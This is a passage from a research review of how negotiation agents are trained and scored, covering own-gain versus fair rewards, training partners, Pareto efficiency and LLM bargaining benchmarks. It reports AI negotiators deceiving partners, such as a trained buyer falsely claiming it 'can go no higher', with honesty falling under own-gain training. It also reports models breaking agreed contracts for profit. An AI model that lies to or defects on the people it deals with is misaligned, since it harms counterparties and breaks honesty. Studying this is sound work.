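| Own gain | Own-gain | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 13.39 | 9.71% |

Fair agents and their human partners earned an average of 11.67 joint points, compared with 10.72 for own-gain agents and their partners (p = 0.02). Most of the difference went to the people, who earned 5.73 points with fair agents and 5.16 with own-gain agents (p = 0.03). The agents' own points did not differ significantly.

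But the effect of the reward depended significantly on the training partner (p = 0.005 for the interaction). The fair agents did about equally well whichever partner they trained with. The own-gain agent trained against an own-gain partner earned 1.8 more joint points than the one trained against the imitation model, a difference more than twice its standard error.

The own-gain agent with the own-gain partner has the highest joint points in the table, but it leads the best fair agent by only 0.18, and the standard errors of the two averages are 0.48 and 0.43. Chawla and colleagues describe this agent as superior to the other variants, but a safer reading is that an own-gain agent with a suitable training partner did about as well as a fair one, and that both did better than an own-gain agent trained in the standard way.

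The fair agents' advantage came from reaching agreement more often. When agents did agree, those trained with the own-gain reward averaged more joint points, whichever partner they trained with. This average favors stubborn agents because it leaves out failures, but that can't explain the largest difference. Even with failures counted as 0, the own-gain agent trained with the own-gain partner averaged 12.09 joint points, slightly more than the 12.01 that the fair agent trained with the same partner averaged over agreements alone.

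Two of the published conversations show how fair agents can waste points. In one, a person asked for the hat and two of the three books, and the agent agreed at once. The agent scored 4 and the person 8. The books were worth nothing to the person and 2 points each to the agent, so both could have scored 8 if the agent had kept all three.

In the other conversation, the agent scored 7 and the person 5. The agent kept two hats that were worth nothing to it and 2 points each to the person. Giving up one hat would have made the score (7, 7) and raised the agent's reward from 5.5 to 7. Giving up both would have made it (7, 9), the only efficient deal of the three, but the gap would again have been two points and the agent's reward 5.5. Two conversations can't establish how common such deals were, but the second has the same defect as Bob's preference for (7, 7).

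### What an agreeable partner fails to teach

Most of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so a model trained to imitate them learns that negotiations usually end that way. In the running example, the imitation model, playing Bob, accepted a deal worth nothing to him. Larger models can have the same tendency. Hua and colleagues found that training small language models only by imitation raised their over-concession to 29.4%.

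An own-gain agent that trains with such a partner misjudges the risk of holding out. An imitation model may give in often enough that holding out increases the agent's reward, but people may give in less often. The agent still holds out when it bargains with people, because its training never penalized this.

One of Chawla and colleagues' transcripts has this outcome. The own-gain agent trained against the imitation model first asked for two hats and two books, which would have given it 10 points and left the person with three balls worth 6. The person wanted both books and offered everything else. The agent then demanded the books and the balls, although the balls were worth nothing to it. That would have left the person with two hats that were worth nothing to them, and the negotiation ended in a walkaway.

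An own-gain partner supplied the missing experience. The partner had learned to insist, so an agent that also insisted would reach the limit of 20 utterances and score 0. To score above 0, the agent had to concede something, and it did best by conceding items that mattered more to its partner than to itself.

In one conversation with a person, the agent trained this way gave up a book worth 2 points to it and 10 to the person. The agent finished with 7 points and the person with 10. Chawla and colleagues present this as a creative solution. It is a good trade but not quite Pareto-efficient, because the person also received a hat that was worth nothing to them and 1 point to the agent.

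A fair partner was no better a training partner than the imitation model, even though the fair reward gives an agent a reason to refuse lopsided deals. With α = 0.75, that reward still favours accepting any deal that gives the agent more than three sevenths of the other side's points. When Chawla and colleagues later paired the own-gain agent with the fair agent it had trained against, the own-gain agent averaged 8.36 points and the fair agent 4.70. The fair agent got more than half as many points as its partner, so on average it still did better by accepting. The two agreed about 98% of the time, estimated by dividing their joint points over all negotiations by their joint points per agreement. The same calculation gives only about 81% for the own-gain agent and its own-gain training partner.

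### The six agents against one another

Chawla and colleagues ran 388 negotiations for each pairing of the six agents, including each agent with a copy of itself. The table averages their published results over all six opponents, with walkaways counted as 0.

| Reward | Training partner | Own points | Opponent's points | Joint points | Joint points with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.8 | 7.4 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
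| Fair | Fair | 6.2 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Fair | Own-gain | 5.8 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Own gain | Imitation | 5.4 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Own gain | Fair | 5.1 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Own gain | Own-gain | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

The standard own-gain agent, trained against the imitation model, could exploit a soft opponent. It beat the fair agent trained with the same partner by 8.67 points to 4.72. It earned almost nothing against a copy of itself, because the two usually repeated their demands until time ran out. Their joint score of 2.2 points implies that they agreed in roughly one negotiation in six.

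The own-gain agent trained with the own-gain partner avoided both problems. It scored 5.68 and 5.49 against the two stubborn agents, while no fair agent scored more than 4.72 against either. It also reached agreement with a copy of itself about four times in five, and those agreements averaged 14.3 joint points, the highest of any pairing. Averaged over all six opponents, however, one fair agent matched its individual score, and another had the highest joint points. These averages depend on the mix of opponents, half of which were fair agents. Training against a stubborn negotiator makes more sense for an agent that is likely to meet many of them.

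### What people thought of the agents

After negotiating, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and their liking for the agent from 1 to 5. Both ratings were significantly higher for fair agents. Average satisfaction was between 4.23 and 4.33 for the three fair agents. It was 3.96 for the own-gain agent trained with the own-gain partner, and 3.49 and 3.63 for the other two.

Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the higher scores people earned with fair agents, but scores can't be the whole explanation. People who met the own-gain agent trained against an own-gain partner scored the most, 6.18 points, yet were less satisfied than people who met any of the fair agents. Perhaps they disliked the haggling, since their conversations averaged 6.3 utterances, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the fair agents. A designer who expects people to return may care about this difference in satisfaction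 even when the points are equal.

### Finding a partner that refuses

Chawla and colleagues used one small recurrent architecture and appear to have trained one network for each combination. Their standard errors measure variation between conversations, so they don't show whether the six agents would rank the same way after retraining. The participants were native English speakers in the United States, and negotiators elsewhere may react differently to a stubborn partner. How well the agents did was not significantly different between participants whom a personality test classed as prosocial and those it classed as self-interested.

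Training against several kinds of partner could teach an agent when to insist and when to concede, but training became unstable when Chawla and colleagues tried it. They suggest that conversations in Deal or No Deal are too short for an agent to work out what sort of partner it has. Kwon and colleagues instead update the partner with data from an expert. Researchers also have to choose a partner when they train language models to bargain by reinforcement learning, as in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

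A negotiator's results can vary greatly depending on its partner, even without further training. *ASTRA* (2025) tested a language-model negotiator in the camping game from CaSiNo, with 100 negotiations for each kind of partner. The negotiator failed to reach a deal in 16 negotiations with an ordinary partner, 35 with a partner designed to be fair and 85 with a greedy one.

A designer can also write the refusals into a simulated partner by hand. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, the simulated partner may leave in the later rounds if the current offer is beyond its limit, and it becomes more likely to do so as the deadline approaches. An agent can still bargain hard within that limit without causing the partner to leave.

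This rule would never make a player walk away in Deal or No Deal, because no division is worth less than the 0 points a player gets for leaving. People leave anyway, so a realistic partner for that game needs another reason to refuse. Fehr and Schmidt's formula could supply one, with α controlling how much inequality the partner tolerates. Bob would refuse anything below three sevenths of Alice's points at α = 0.75, and anything below 80% of them at α = 4.

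## Language models rewarded for their own gain

Most of the agents described so far were small networks trained for one game. A large language model can bargain without game-specific training if someone gives it preferences and asks it to negotiate. *From Chats to Markets* tested the quality of the resulting deals using AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 simulated negotiations over online purchases, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each contract sets a price and several other terms, such as the length of a lease or the return policy, and each side has private values for these terms. In the main tests, one model plays every buyer and every seller.

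Changing the price in such contracts doesn't change the joint utility, because every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses. Changing the other terms can. Suppose a longer lease costs a tenant $30 in lost flexibility and saves the landlord $100. If they lengthen the lease and cut the rent by $60 overall, the tenant ends up $30 better off and the landlord $40. As long as the parties can adjust the price like this, any contract with less than the highest possible joint utility is Pareto-inefficient, because they could improve the other terms and use the price to share the gain. All efficient contracts therefore have the same joint utility, whereas the totals of Alice and Bob's five efficient deals range from 10 to 15.

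Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier, within a small margin, in 21.2% of its agreements, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. The paper also counted the deals that were both efficient and fair. A deal was fair if the product of the two sides' shares of the highest possible joint utility was at least 0.20, which on the frontier means that the worse-off side gets at least 28%. Claude met both conditions in 8.5% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%, and no model exceeded 8.9%. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, as negotiators, but did not calculate Pareto efficiency.

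Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations, depending on the model, ran out of time without an agreement. But the agreements captured on average only 57% to 67% of the highest possible joint utility. Some of the shortfall may come from choosing the wrong partner. In 120 of the tasks there are several buyers or sellers, and the benchmark compares each deal with the best that any pair could have made.

AgenticPay's main score uses the product of the two sides' shares, as the Nash solution does. A 90/10 split of the highest joint utility therefore scores the same as a deal that gives each side 30%, although the second deal wastes 40% of the value. Any quick, valid deal gets about 20 points out of 100 regardless of its quality, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 42.3.

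Agents negotiate somewhat better when they think about the other side. In AgenticPay, agents privately write down estimates of their partner's limit and tactics before each message. Removing this step lowered the score of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 30.9 to 27.4 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller.

### Agreements that someone has to keep

In AgenticPay and Deal or No Deal, a deal takes effect as soon as both sides accept it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tests what happens when the parties must also carry it out. Two language models, a customer and a supplier, negotiate a catering contract in ordinary English. Several weeks of payments and production follow, in which prices, spoilage and delivery losses can vary at random.

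The value of such a contract depends on later events, so the researchers calculated each side's expected payoff if it honoured the contract for as long as the other did. The models agreed on mutually beneficial contracts when there was little randomness, but in one highly random environment only 3 of 9 pairings of models did. A simple program did better. It starts with a high target, lowers it towards the value of its outside option as the deadline approaches, and accepts any offer that meets the target. The models also included clauses for unexpected events only when the prompt asked for them, though such clauses could have improved the contracts.

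After signing, the models broke their contracts with cooperative partners for extra profit in 16% to 90% of runs, and did so about as often when the contract was easy to satisfy. Telling them not to, or giving them an institutional incentive to comply, lowered the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also substantially reduced their earnings. A model can therefore accept a contract that is good for both sides and still leave its partner worse off by breaking it. The training experiments below calculate the reward when the agents reach agreement, so what an agent does afterwards doesn't affect it.

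### Rewards that a program can calculate

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program calculates the reward from the outcome, so no person or language model has to judge the result. Negotiation suits this method well. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a lamp and the seller will accept no less than $60. If they agree on $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10. The buyer's reward is typically its share of the total gain, 30/40 or 0.75.

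Using shares keeps expensive products from dominating the training. A buyer that captures half of the $2 available on a bag of rice gets the same reward as one that captures half of the $200 available on a laptop. The program needs both sides' limits to calculate the share, but the buyer doesn't need to see the seller's limit.

Each attempt's credit comes from comparing it with other attempts at the same scenario, as in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiment, but here the reward counts only the model's own gain.

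Four studies from 2026 trained models in this way, three of them on haggling over a price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as both buyers and sellers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters as a buyer, as a seller and as both at once. The fourth study, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models of four sizes as sellers negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 issues.

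The table shows how each study scored the outcome for the learning model, leaving aside smaller terms for such things as correct formatting.

| Study | Acceptable deal | No deal | Deal beyond the model's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* | its share, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | its share, 0 to 1 | 0 | below 0, down to −1 |
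| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | its share, 0 to 1 | 0 | below 0 |
| *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* | its utility, 0 to 1 | −0.3 | none, since every contract scores at least 0 |

### When walking away and losing money both earn nothing

Suppose a seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $50, so no price suits both. In eight attempts, the model playing the seller walks away six times and sells for $50 twice. Under the first reward in the table, all eight attempts earn 0 for their outcome, so training doesn't favor walking away. Any penalty for a loss would change this. Because the credit formula divides by the group's standard deviation, each walkaway would receive a credit of about +0.6 and each sale about −1.7, whatever the penalty's size, other things being equal.

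*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* used this reward in the second of two training stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In the second, they learned by reinforcement against GPT-4.1. The researchers then tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training. The table shows three results across the stages.

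| Model and role | Result | Partner | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, seller | Sold at a loss when no good deal existed | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| | | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| 14 billion, seller | Reached agreement when a good deal existed | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
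| 8 billion, buyer | Its share of the joint utility in each deal | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

Imitation made the models more selective, and reinforcement learning largely undid the change. The paper attributes this to the reward, which is a convincing explanation for the small seller's losses. A good deal existed in about 65% of the simulated scenarios, and the model was rewarded for closing in those. Nothing in the other 35% taught it not to close. Even so, the seller with 14 billion parameters sold at a loss in at most 0.25% of negotiations with no good deal at every stage, so the larger model avoided these losses without the reward teaching it to.

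The reward's treatment of losses can't explain why the buyer's share fell, because reinforcement learning lowered the quantity that this part of the reward measures. After imitation, the small buyer closed about 70% of the negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a good deal existed, and kept 40.8% of the joint utility per deal. With failures counted as 0, its average was about 28%. After reinforcement learning, it kept 20.4% per deal, so its average could not have exceeded 20.4% even if it had closed every deal.

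The reward for consistency, worth up to 0.5, may also have contributed. The model could lose it by accepting an offer worse than one it had already rejected, or by proposing terms worse than those its partner had turned down. A buyer that accepts early has fewer chances to make either mistake. The researchers describe the experiment as a pilot and did not train models on different versions of the reward, so the reward's effects remain uncertain.

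The larger seller benefited from becoming less selective, because both parties gained from the extra agreements. After imitation, it reached agreement with GPT-4.1 in only 49.3% of the negotiations where a good deal existed. Sellers trained by imitation kept at most 68% of the joint utility in any price range, so this one averaged no more than about 34% with failures counted as 0. After reinforcement learning, it kept only 40.2% per deal but closed nearly every deal, so its average rose to about 40%.

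### Other values for no deal

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gave its buyer 0 for failing to agree and a negative reward for a deal that cost more than its budget. Even proposing a price above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. The buyer's over-budget proposals fell from 10.35% to 0.10%, mostly within the first few training updates. The model was larger than those in the bilateral-trade study and trained against a different partner, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But the decline is what one would expect from a reward that makes no deal better than an over-budget one.

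*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* does the opposite. Its sellers receive −0.3 for failing to agree, while even the worst possible contract is worth 0. A seller facing that contract should always accept it, so in effect it has no outside option. The penalty also makes holding out less attractive when the available contract is good. Suppose a seller can take a contract worth 0.5 or hold out for one worth 0.6. Holding out is the better choice if its chance of success is above 83% when failure is worth 0, or above 89% when failure is worth −0.3.

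This choice makes sense in a simulation whose designer has decided every contract is acceptable. But a company's worst contract might lose money, and a seller trained with this reward has never had a reason to refuse it. The company would have to keep such contracts out of the negotiation by other means. The researchers fixed the penalty before training and never varied it, so the results don't show how much of the sellers' behaviour depends on it.

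Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave 0 for no deal, but how far that fell below the other scores didn't affect training. They ran each scenario sixteen times, ranked the attempts from worst to best, and calculated the credit from the ranks. Suppose a model can take a deal that gives it 50% of the joint utility or hold out for 55%. Holding out raises its average share only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time, but raises its average rank if it succeeds more than half the time, because a successful attempt ranks above the safe deal even when the difference is small. Ranking keeps a single extreme result from distorting an update, but it may also encourage a model to risk a good deal for a slightly better one.

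### When price is the only issue

Any price a buyer and a seller agree on between their limits is Pareto-efficient and gives the same joint utility, which is the difference between those limits. If the seller will accept no less than $60 for a lamp and the buyer will pay no more than $100, their joint utility is $40 at any price in that range. Training a model for its own gain can therefore change the joint utility of a price negotiation only by changing how often the parties agree.

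After training, the buyer with 30 billion parameters closed more deals and made this division far more lopsided. The table compares the model before and after training, in negotiations with the kind of seller it trained against. The last two rows count failed negotiations as 0 by multiplying the agreement rate by each side's average share per deal.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
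| Agreement rate | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Buyer's share in each deal | 23.9% | 83.9% |
| Buyer's share of all available joint utility | 18% | 77% |
| Seller's share of all available joint utility | 56% | 15% |

Joint utility rose by about a quarter because more negotiations ended in a deal, but the seller lost nearly three quarters of what it had been getting. Someone who looked only at the joint utility or the agreement rate would conclude that training had made the buyer more cooperative.

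*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that the buyer learned in four phases. First, it opened with lower and lower offers. After about twelve training updates, its demands became so extreme that sellers often refused, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point. It then raised its offers a little, and agreements recovered. In the last thirty updates, its opening offers fell again, but it argued for longer and still reached agreement about 90% of the time. The seller's refusals were essential to this result. Like Chawla and colleagues' small negotiators, the buyer was rewarded for its own gain and learned to moderate its demands when its training partner sometimes refused to concede.

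The trained buyer was less successful at reaching agreement with other sellers. It closed 75.0% of negotiations with a GPT-5.4 seller, up from 60.5% before training, but an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4% with the same seller. With a seller that pleaded desperately for a higher price, the trained buyer closed 76.6% and the GPT-5.4 buyer closed 89.3%. So own-gain training raised joint utility compared with the weak starting model, but not to the level that a stronger untrained model achieved with these two sellers.

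Hard bargaining doesn't have to reduce the number of deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also reports a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations between five models from 2025, none of them trained for the task. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller. Its first asking price averaged about three times its minimum, but it then conceded quickly. It kept 77.0% of the joint utility and closed 95.6% of the possible deals, more than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, kept only 24.3% of the joint utility and closed the smallest share of possible deals, 86.4%.

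But agreement rates can also rise because a partner accepts bad deals. In negotiations where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of its meetings with o3, while o3 never did so against a copy of itself.

### Prices and honesty

In one of the 30B buyer's negotiations, a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the model offered $50 and then $56, which left it with no gain. After training, it offered $10, $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The buyer could have paid $26 more, so the own-gain reward gave it credit for a false statement.

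Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this side of bargaining directly. In their game, a buyer and a seller each submit a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Their price limits always leave room for a deal that benefits both. Depending on the negotiation, both know both limits, only one does, or each knows only its own.

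GPT-5.2 scored how honest the models were about their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant complete openness even at the speaker's expense. Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, already scored between 1.01 and 1.26 when only they knew both sides' limits. Their misleading claims didn't get them better prices. With all five models, the side that knew less took more than half of the joint utility, the opposite of what economic theory predicts.

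The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in one role while an untrained copy played the other. Training a buyer that knew both limits lowered the average price by 45% of the gap between them. Training a seller that knew both raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the learning algorithm. With the second algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The untrained buyer evidently did not reliably refuse such prices, and the seller, rewarded only for its own gain, learned to charge them.

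Honesty also fell, by 0.35 for the buyer and by as much as 0.72 for the seller. The reward had no term for deception, and training penalized moving too far from the original model. These results are good evidence that an own-gain reward can make a negotiator less honest, but the estimate of the effect's size depends on a single judge. In the paper's example, the messages before and after training are almost the same bland pleasantries, while the prices become much more extreme. The judge also saw the prices, so some of the fall may reflect inflated offers rather than false statements.

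Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single model to play both buyer and seller, rewarding each side for its own share, to test whether the two sides would learn to resist each other and restore balance. The trained pair settled on prices that mostly favoured the seller, and closed fewer deals than the untrained pair. When only one side knew both limits, joint utility fell by up to 14% of the amount available. Every negotiation in this game could have ended in a good deal, so a 14% fall means about 14 lost deals in every hundred. When only the buyer knew both limits, sellers gained 0.15 on average and buyers lost 0.22.

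Using ranks instead of shares could explain some of the lost deals, since it can make a small gain seem worth a large risk. The researchers also used one small model for both roles and prevented it from reasoning step by step, so other models might reach a different balance.

### When there are several issues

Own gain and joint utility are more closely connected when the parties can trade one issue for another. Sajja and colleagues calculate a Pareto frontier by fixing the least that one side will accept, finding the best contract for the other side that meets this minimum, and repeating this for different minimums.

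An agent rewarded only for its own gain faces much the same problem when its partner has a firm minimum. If Alice knew Bob's values, her best deal would depend on what he would refuse: (8, 7) if he refused anything below 7 points, (6, 8) if he refused anything below 8, and (10, 0) if he accepted anything. All three deals are efficient, even though Alice's reward doesn't count Bob's points. But she first has to find out what he values.

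*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* tested how far this works in practice. The two sides always want opposite things on some issues in its contracts, such as price, while on others each has its own preferred option. One trained seller, asking $42,500 for a car, agreed to the buyer's offer of $40,000 on condition that the deal included an annual service plan and accessories. Such an exchange creates value if the extras matter more than the $2,500 difference to the seller and less than it to the buyer.

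The researchers trained four versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. They then tested each in 1,152 negotiations with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also varied the *learning rate*, which controls how far each training update changes the model. The table shows how utilities changed compared with the same model before training. Each side's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

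| Learning rate | Size (billions) | Seller | Buyer | Joint utility | Joint change clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.3 | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 | no |
| | 4.5 | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 | yes |
| | 12 | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 | no |
| | 31 | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 | no |
| Tripled | 2.3 | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 | yes |
| | 4.5 | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 | yes |
| | 12 | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 | yes |
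| | 31 | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 | yes |
| Ten times | 2.3 | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 | no |

No version of the training raised the average buyer's utility. At the basic rate, the two largest sellers gained mostly at the buyer's expense, with the buyer losing 88% and 93% as much as they gained. At the tripled rate, under the same reward, the buyer lost only about half as much as these sellers gained and joint utility rose, so part of their gain was new value rather than a transfer from the buyer.

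The comparison leaves out every negotiation that either the trained or the untrained seller failed to close, so it could hide a loss from extra failures. The sellers' overall scores do include failures, each counted as −0.3. For the three largest sellers at the tripled rate, the overall score rose by 0.076 to 0.089, almost exactly as much as their utility in the table. Their failures therefore can't have increased much, and the rise in joint utility appears to be real.

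The smallest seller at the basic rate gained 0.025 in utility in the table but only 0.001 in overall score. This seller must have failed to reach a deal more often, which would cancel at least part of the small increase in joint utility. The seller trained at ten times the basic rate shows the same pattern, gaining 0.105 in utility and 0.050 in overall score. Its closed deals created no extra value, so the additional failures probably left the two sides with less in total than before.

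The study doesn't explain why the tripled rate created more value. Each seller comes from a single training run, the runs at the basic rate lasted nearly twice as long, and the researchers chose this breakdown after seeing the results. For the two largest sellers, at least three quarters of the gain came from issues where the parties want opposite things. Such issues can still create joint utility if one side cares about them more than the other does, as Alice does about the balls. The joint figures also depend on how the researchers scaled the two utilities.

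Training also changed how the largest sellers opened negotiations. Before training, the model with 31 billion parameters named specific terms in its first message in 26.0% of negotiations. After training at the tripled learning rate, it did so in 99.7%, typically naming about two thirds of the contract's terms. A term stays in the draft until somebody changes it, so a seller that writes the first draft can settle many issues by default. If the buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, the seller would have scored 0.757 on average, and its actual average was only 0.135 lower. However, the openings may not be the main cause of the gain, because at the same learning rate the seller with 4.5 billion parameters improved its overall score more than any other seller but named terms in only 20.7% of its openings.

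Some of the apparent skill also depended on the buyer. The seller trained at ten times the basic rate scored 0.175 more against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the other sellers of that size scored between 0.032 and 0.079 more. The seller trained at the higher rate had trained only against GPT models. More than nine tenths of its messages also contained fragments of computer code that the buyer could read.

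## Learning from demonstrations and expert guidance

A reward scores a negotiation after it ends, so the agent must find out by trial and error what it should have said. Imitation learning instead uses recorded negotiations, which show what someone with particular values said at each point in the conversation. It can therefore teach an agent recognisable English, the meaning of a proposal and the habit of closing deals before the agent receives any reward. The designer also doesn't have to decide how to weigh the two parties' utilities.

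But an imitating agent also copies its demonstrators' faults, including the crowdworkers' habit of agreeing quickly. In the bilateral-trade study, the models instead imitated a reasoning model and became more selective, until reinforcement learning undid the change.

### Passive and aggressive agents

To see how much poor demonstrations matter, Kwon and colleagues restricted their training data to human dialogues from Deal or No Deal in which fewer than half of the moves were distinct. The "agree" move was much more common in this set than in the full data. They trained one agent on it by imitation, a second by reinforcement for its own gain, and a third by alternating between the two. Each then bargained with a model trained on the full human dataset, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 training runs.

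The imitation agent was passive and did badly relative to its partner, but a large share of its agreements were Pareto-efficient. The reinforced agent had the largest advantage over its partner, but it reached agreement least often, and its agreements were the least likely to be Pareto-efficient. Interleaving imitation and reinforcement updates produced an agent much like the imitation one, because the imitation updates kept moving it back towards the compromises in the data.

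A passive agent can reach efficient deals only because its partner proposes them. If Alice accepts whatever Bob proposes, and Bob takes the hat and the balls and leaves her the books, they score (2, 10), which is efficient even though Alice has shown no skill at finding trades.

### Teaching the partner to refuse

The guided method keeps Alice's own-gain reward and changes Bob. Alice begins by practising against an imitation model that plays Bob, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The system then gives each practice negotiation a novelty score:

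s = minimum over t of log p(xₜ | earlier moves, Alice's values)

Here xₜ is Alice's move at step t, and p is the probability that Bob's current network assigns to it. A low score means that Alice did something unlike the dialogues Bob learned from. The score depends only on her least probable move, so if her moves had probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.01, it would be log 0.01, or about −4.6.

The system sends the 500 lowest-scoring negotiations to an expert. The expert receives Bob's values and the conversation so far, takes over Bob's side and finishes the negotiation with Alice. The system adds the finished dialogues to Bob's training data and retrains Bob by imitation. Alice then resumes reinforcement learning against the new Bob, and the cycle repeats.

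Suppose Alice has discovered that Bob gives in if she keeps demanding the balls, the hat and a book. Bob's training data contains few examples of such persistent demands, so the negotiation gets a low score and goes to the expert, who refuses and asks for the hat. After retraining, Bob is more likely to refuse too, and the tactic stops working. Bob gets from an expert's replies the experience that Chawla and colleagues' own-gain agent got from a stubborn training partner.

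Kwon and colleagues would like to use human experts, who would need no special training in negotiation. They estimate that a reply takes less than a minute, so 500 replies would take about eight hours. In their experiments, however, the expert was a model trained by imitation on the full human dataset, and the same model served as the test partner.

The guided agent had a high advantage, and it had a higher efficient share and agreement rate than the reinforced agent. The table shows two other measures from the same simulations.

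| Agent | Reached the highest joint score | Both sides scored the same |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 7% | 8% |
| Interleaved | 6% | 7% |
| Guided | 4% | 5% |
| Reinforcement | 3% | 4% |

The guided agent ranks third of four on both, only a point above plain reinforcement. It is a compromise between the aggressive agent and the passive ones, and whether it is the best of them depends on how much the designer values the agent's own utility. On this evidence, a designer who cared only about joint utility would have little reason to prefer it to imitation.

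The expert's influence also declined. Bob's own deals were more efficient than the original imitation model's for the first few rounds of training and then became less so. As Bob learned from the expert, fewer of Alice's moves were unexpected, and the expert supplied a smaller part of each new dialogue.

Sending the most novel dialogues to the expert helped when the starting data was poor, but a random selection worked better with two more varied sets of human dialogues. Kwon and colleagues suggest that once Alice resembles the expert, her most unusual negotiations tend to be her less efficient ones. They also started both agents from random networks, with no human data. With expert guidance, Alice learned to make proposals in her own favour, and her dialogues averaged 12 moves. With reinforcement learning alone, she barely changed from her random start, and her dialogues averaged 5.9 moves.

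They also trained Alice, as well as Bob, directly on the expert's dialogues. This made her deals more efficient but reduced her advantage. One would expect this if the expert's replies tend towards compromise, because Alice would learn to compromise by imitating them. When only Bob imitates the expert, she instead learns what she can still get from him.

### Bargaining with 101 people

The researchers then recruited 101 people in the United States, each of whom bargained with the guided agent, the expert and the comparison agents in random order. The results resembled those of the simulations. The guided agent had a higher advantage than the interleaved one and a higher efficient share than the reinforced one. But on average people outscored the agents, including the expert, which suggests that they bargained harder than the people in the original dataset.

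In one published set of conversations, an agent and a person negotiated over two books, three hats and a ball. Each book was worth 2 points to either side. Only the agent valued the ball, at 6 points, and only the person valued the hats, at 2 points each. The last column shows what both would have scored if the agent had given up the hats and the person had given up the ball.

| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | After removing the waste |
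|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 8 | 6 | (8, 8) |
| Reinforcement | 10 | 4 | (10, 6) |
| Interleaved | 0 | 10 | (6, 10) |

The guided agent's deal was the most even. However, the guided and reinforced agents' deals each wasted 2 points, because each agent kept a hat that was worth nothing to it. The interleaved agent let the person take everything, including the ball.

In a second set, the guided agent found an efficient deal. It took four books, worth 8 points to it and nothing to the person, who took a hat and a ball worth 10 points to them. With the same values, the reinforced agent made a deal worth 4 points to itself and nothing to the person, and the interleaved agent failed to reach a deal. Guidance could evidently produce efficient deals, but two examples are too few to tell how often it did.

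People rated the guided and interleaved agents among the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to have those two represent them. But they also rated the guided agent the biggest pushover and the easiest opponent, and did not consider it an expert negotiator. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were inconsistent. Perhaps people were rating how pleasant each agent had been to face rather than how well it would bargain for them.

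### Did guidance beat a better reward?

Kwon and colleagues conclude that expert guidance balances self-interest and efficiency better than a reward designed to do so. They base this on comparing the guided agent with one given the efficiency bonus. The bonus raised the agreement rate but lowered the share of agreements that were efficient. However, the two agents differed in much more than their rewards.

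| Agent | Source of human behaviour | Training partner | Reward depends on both sides' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency bonus | restricted dialogues | frozen | yes |
| Guided | restricted dialogues, plus replies from a model trained on all of them | retrained repeatedly | no |

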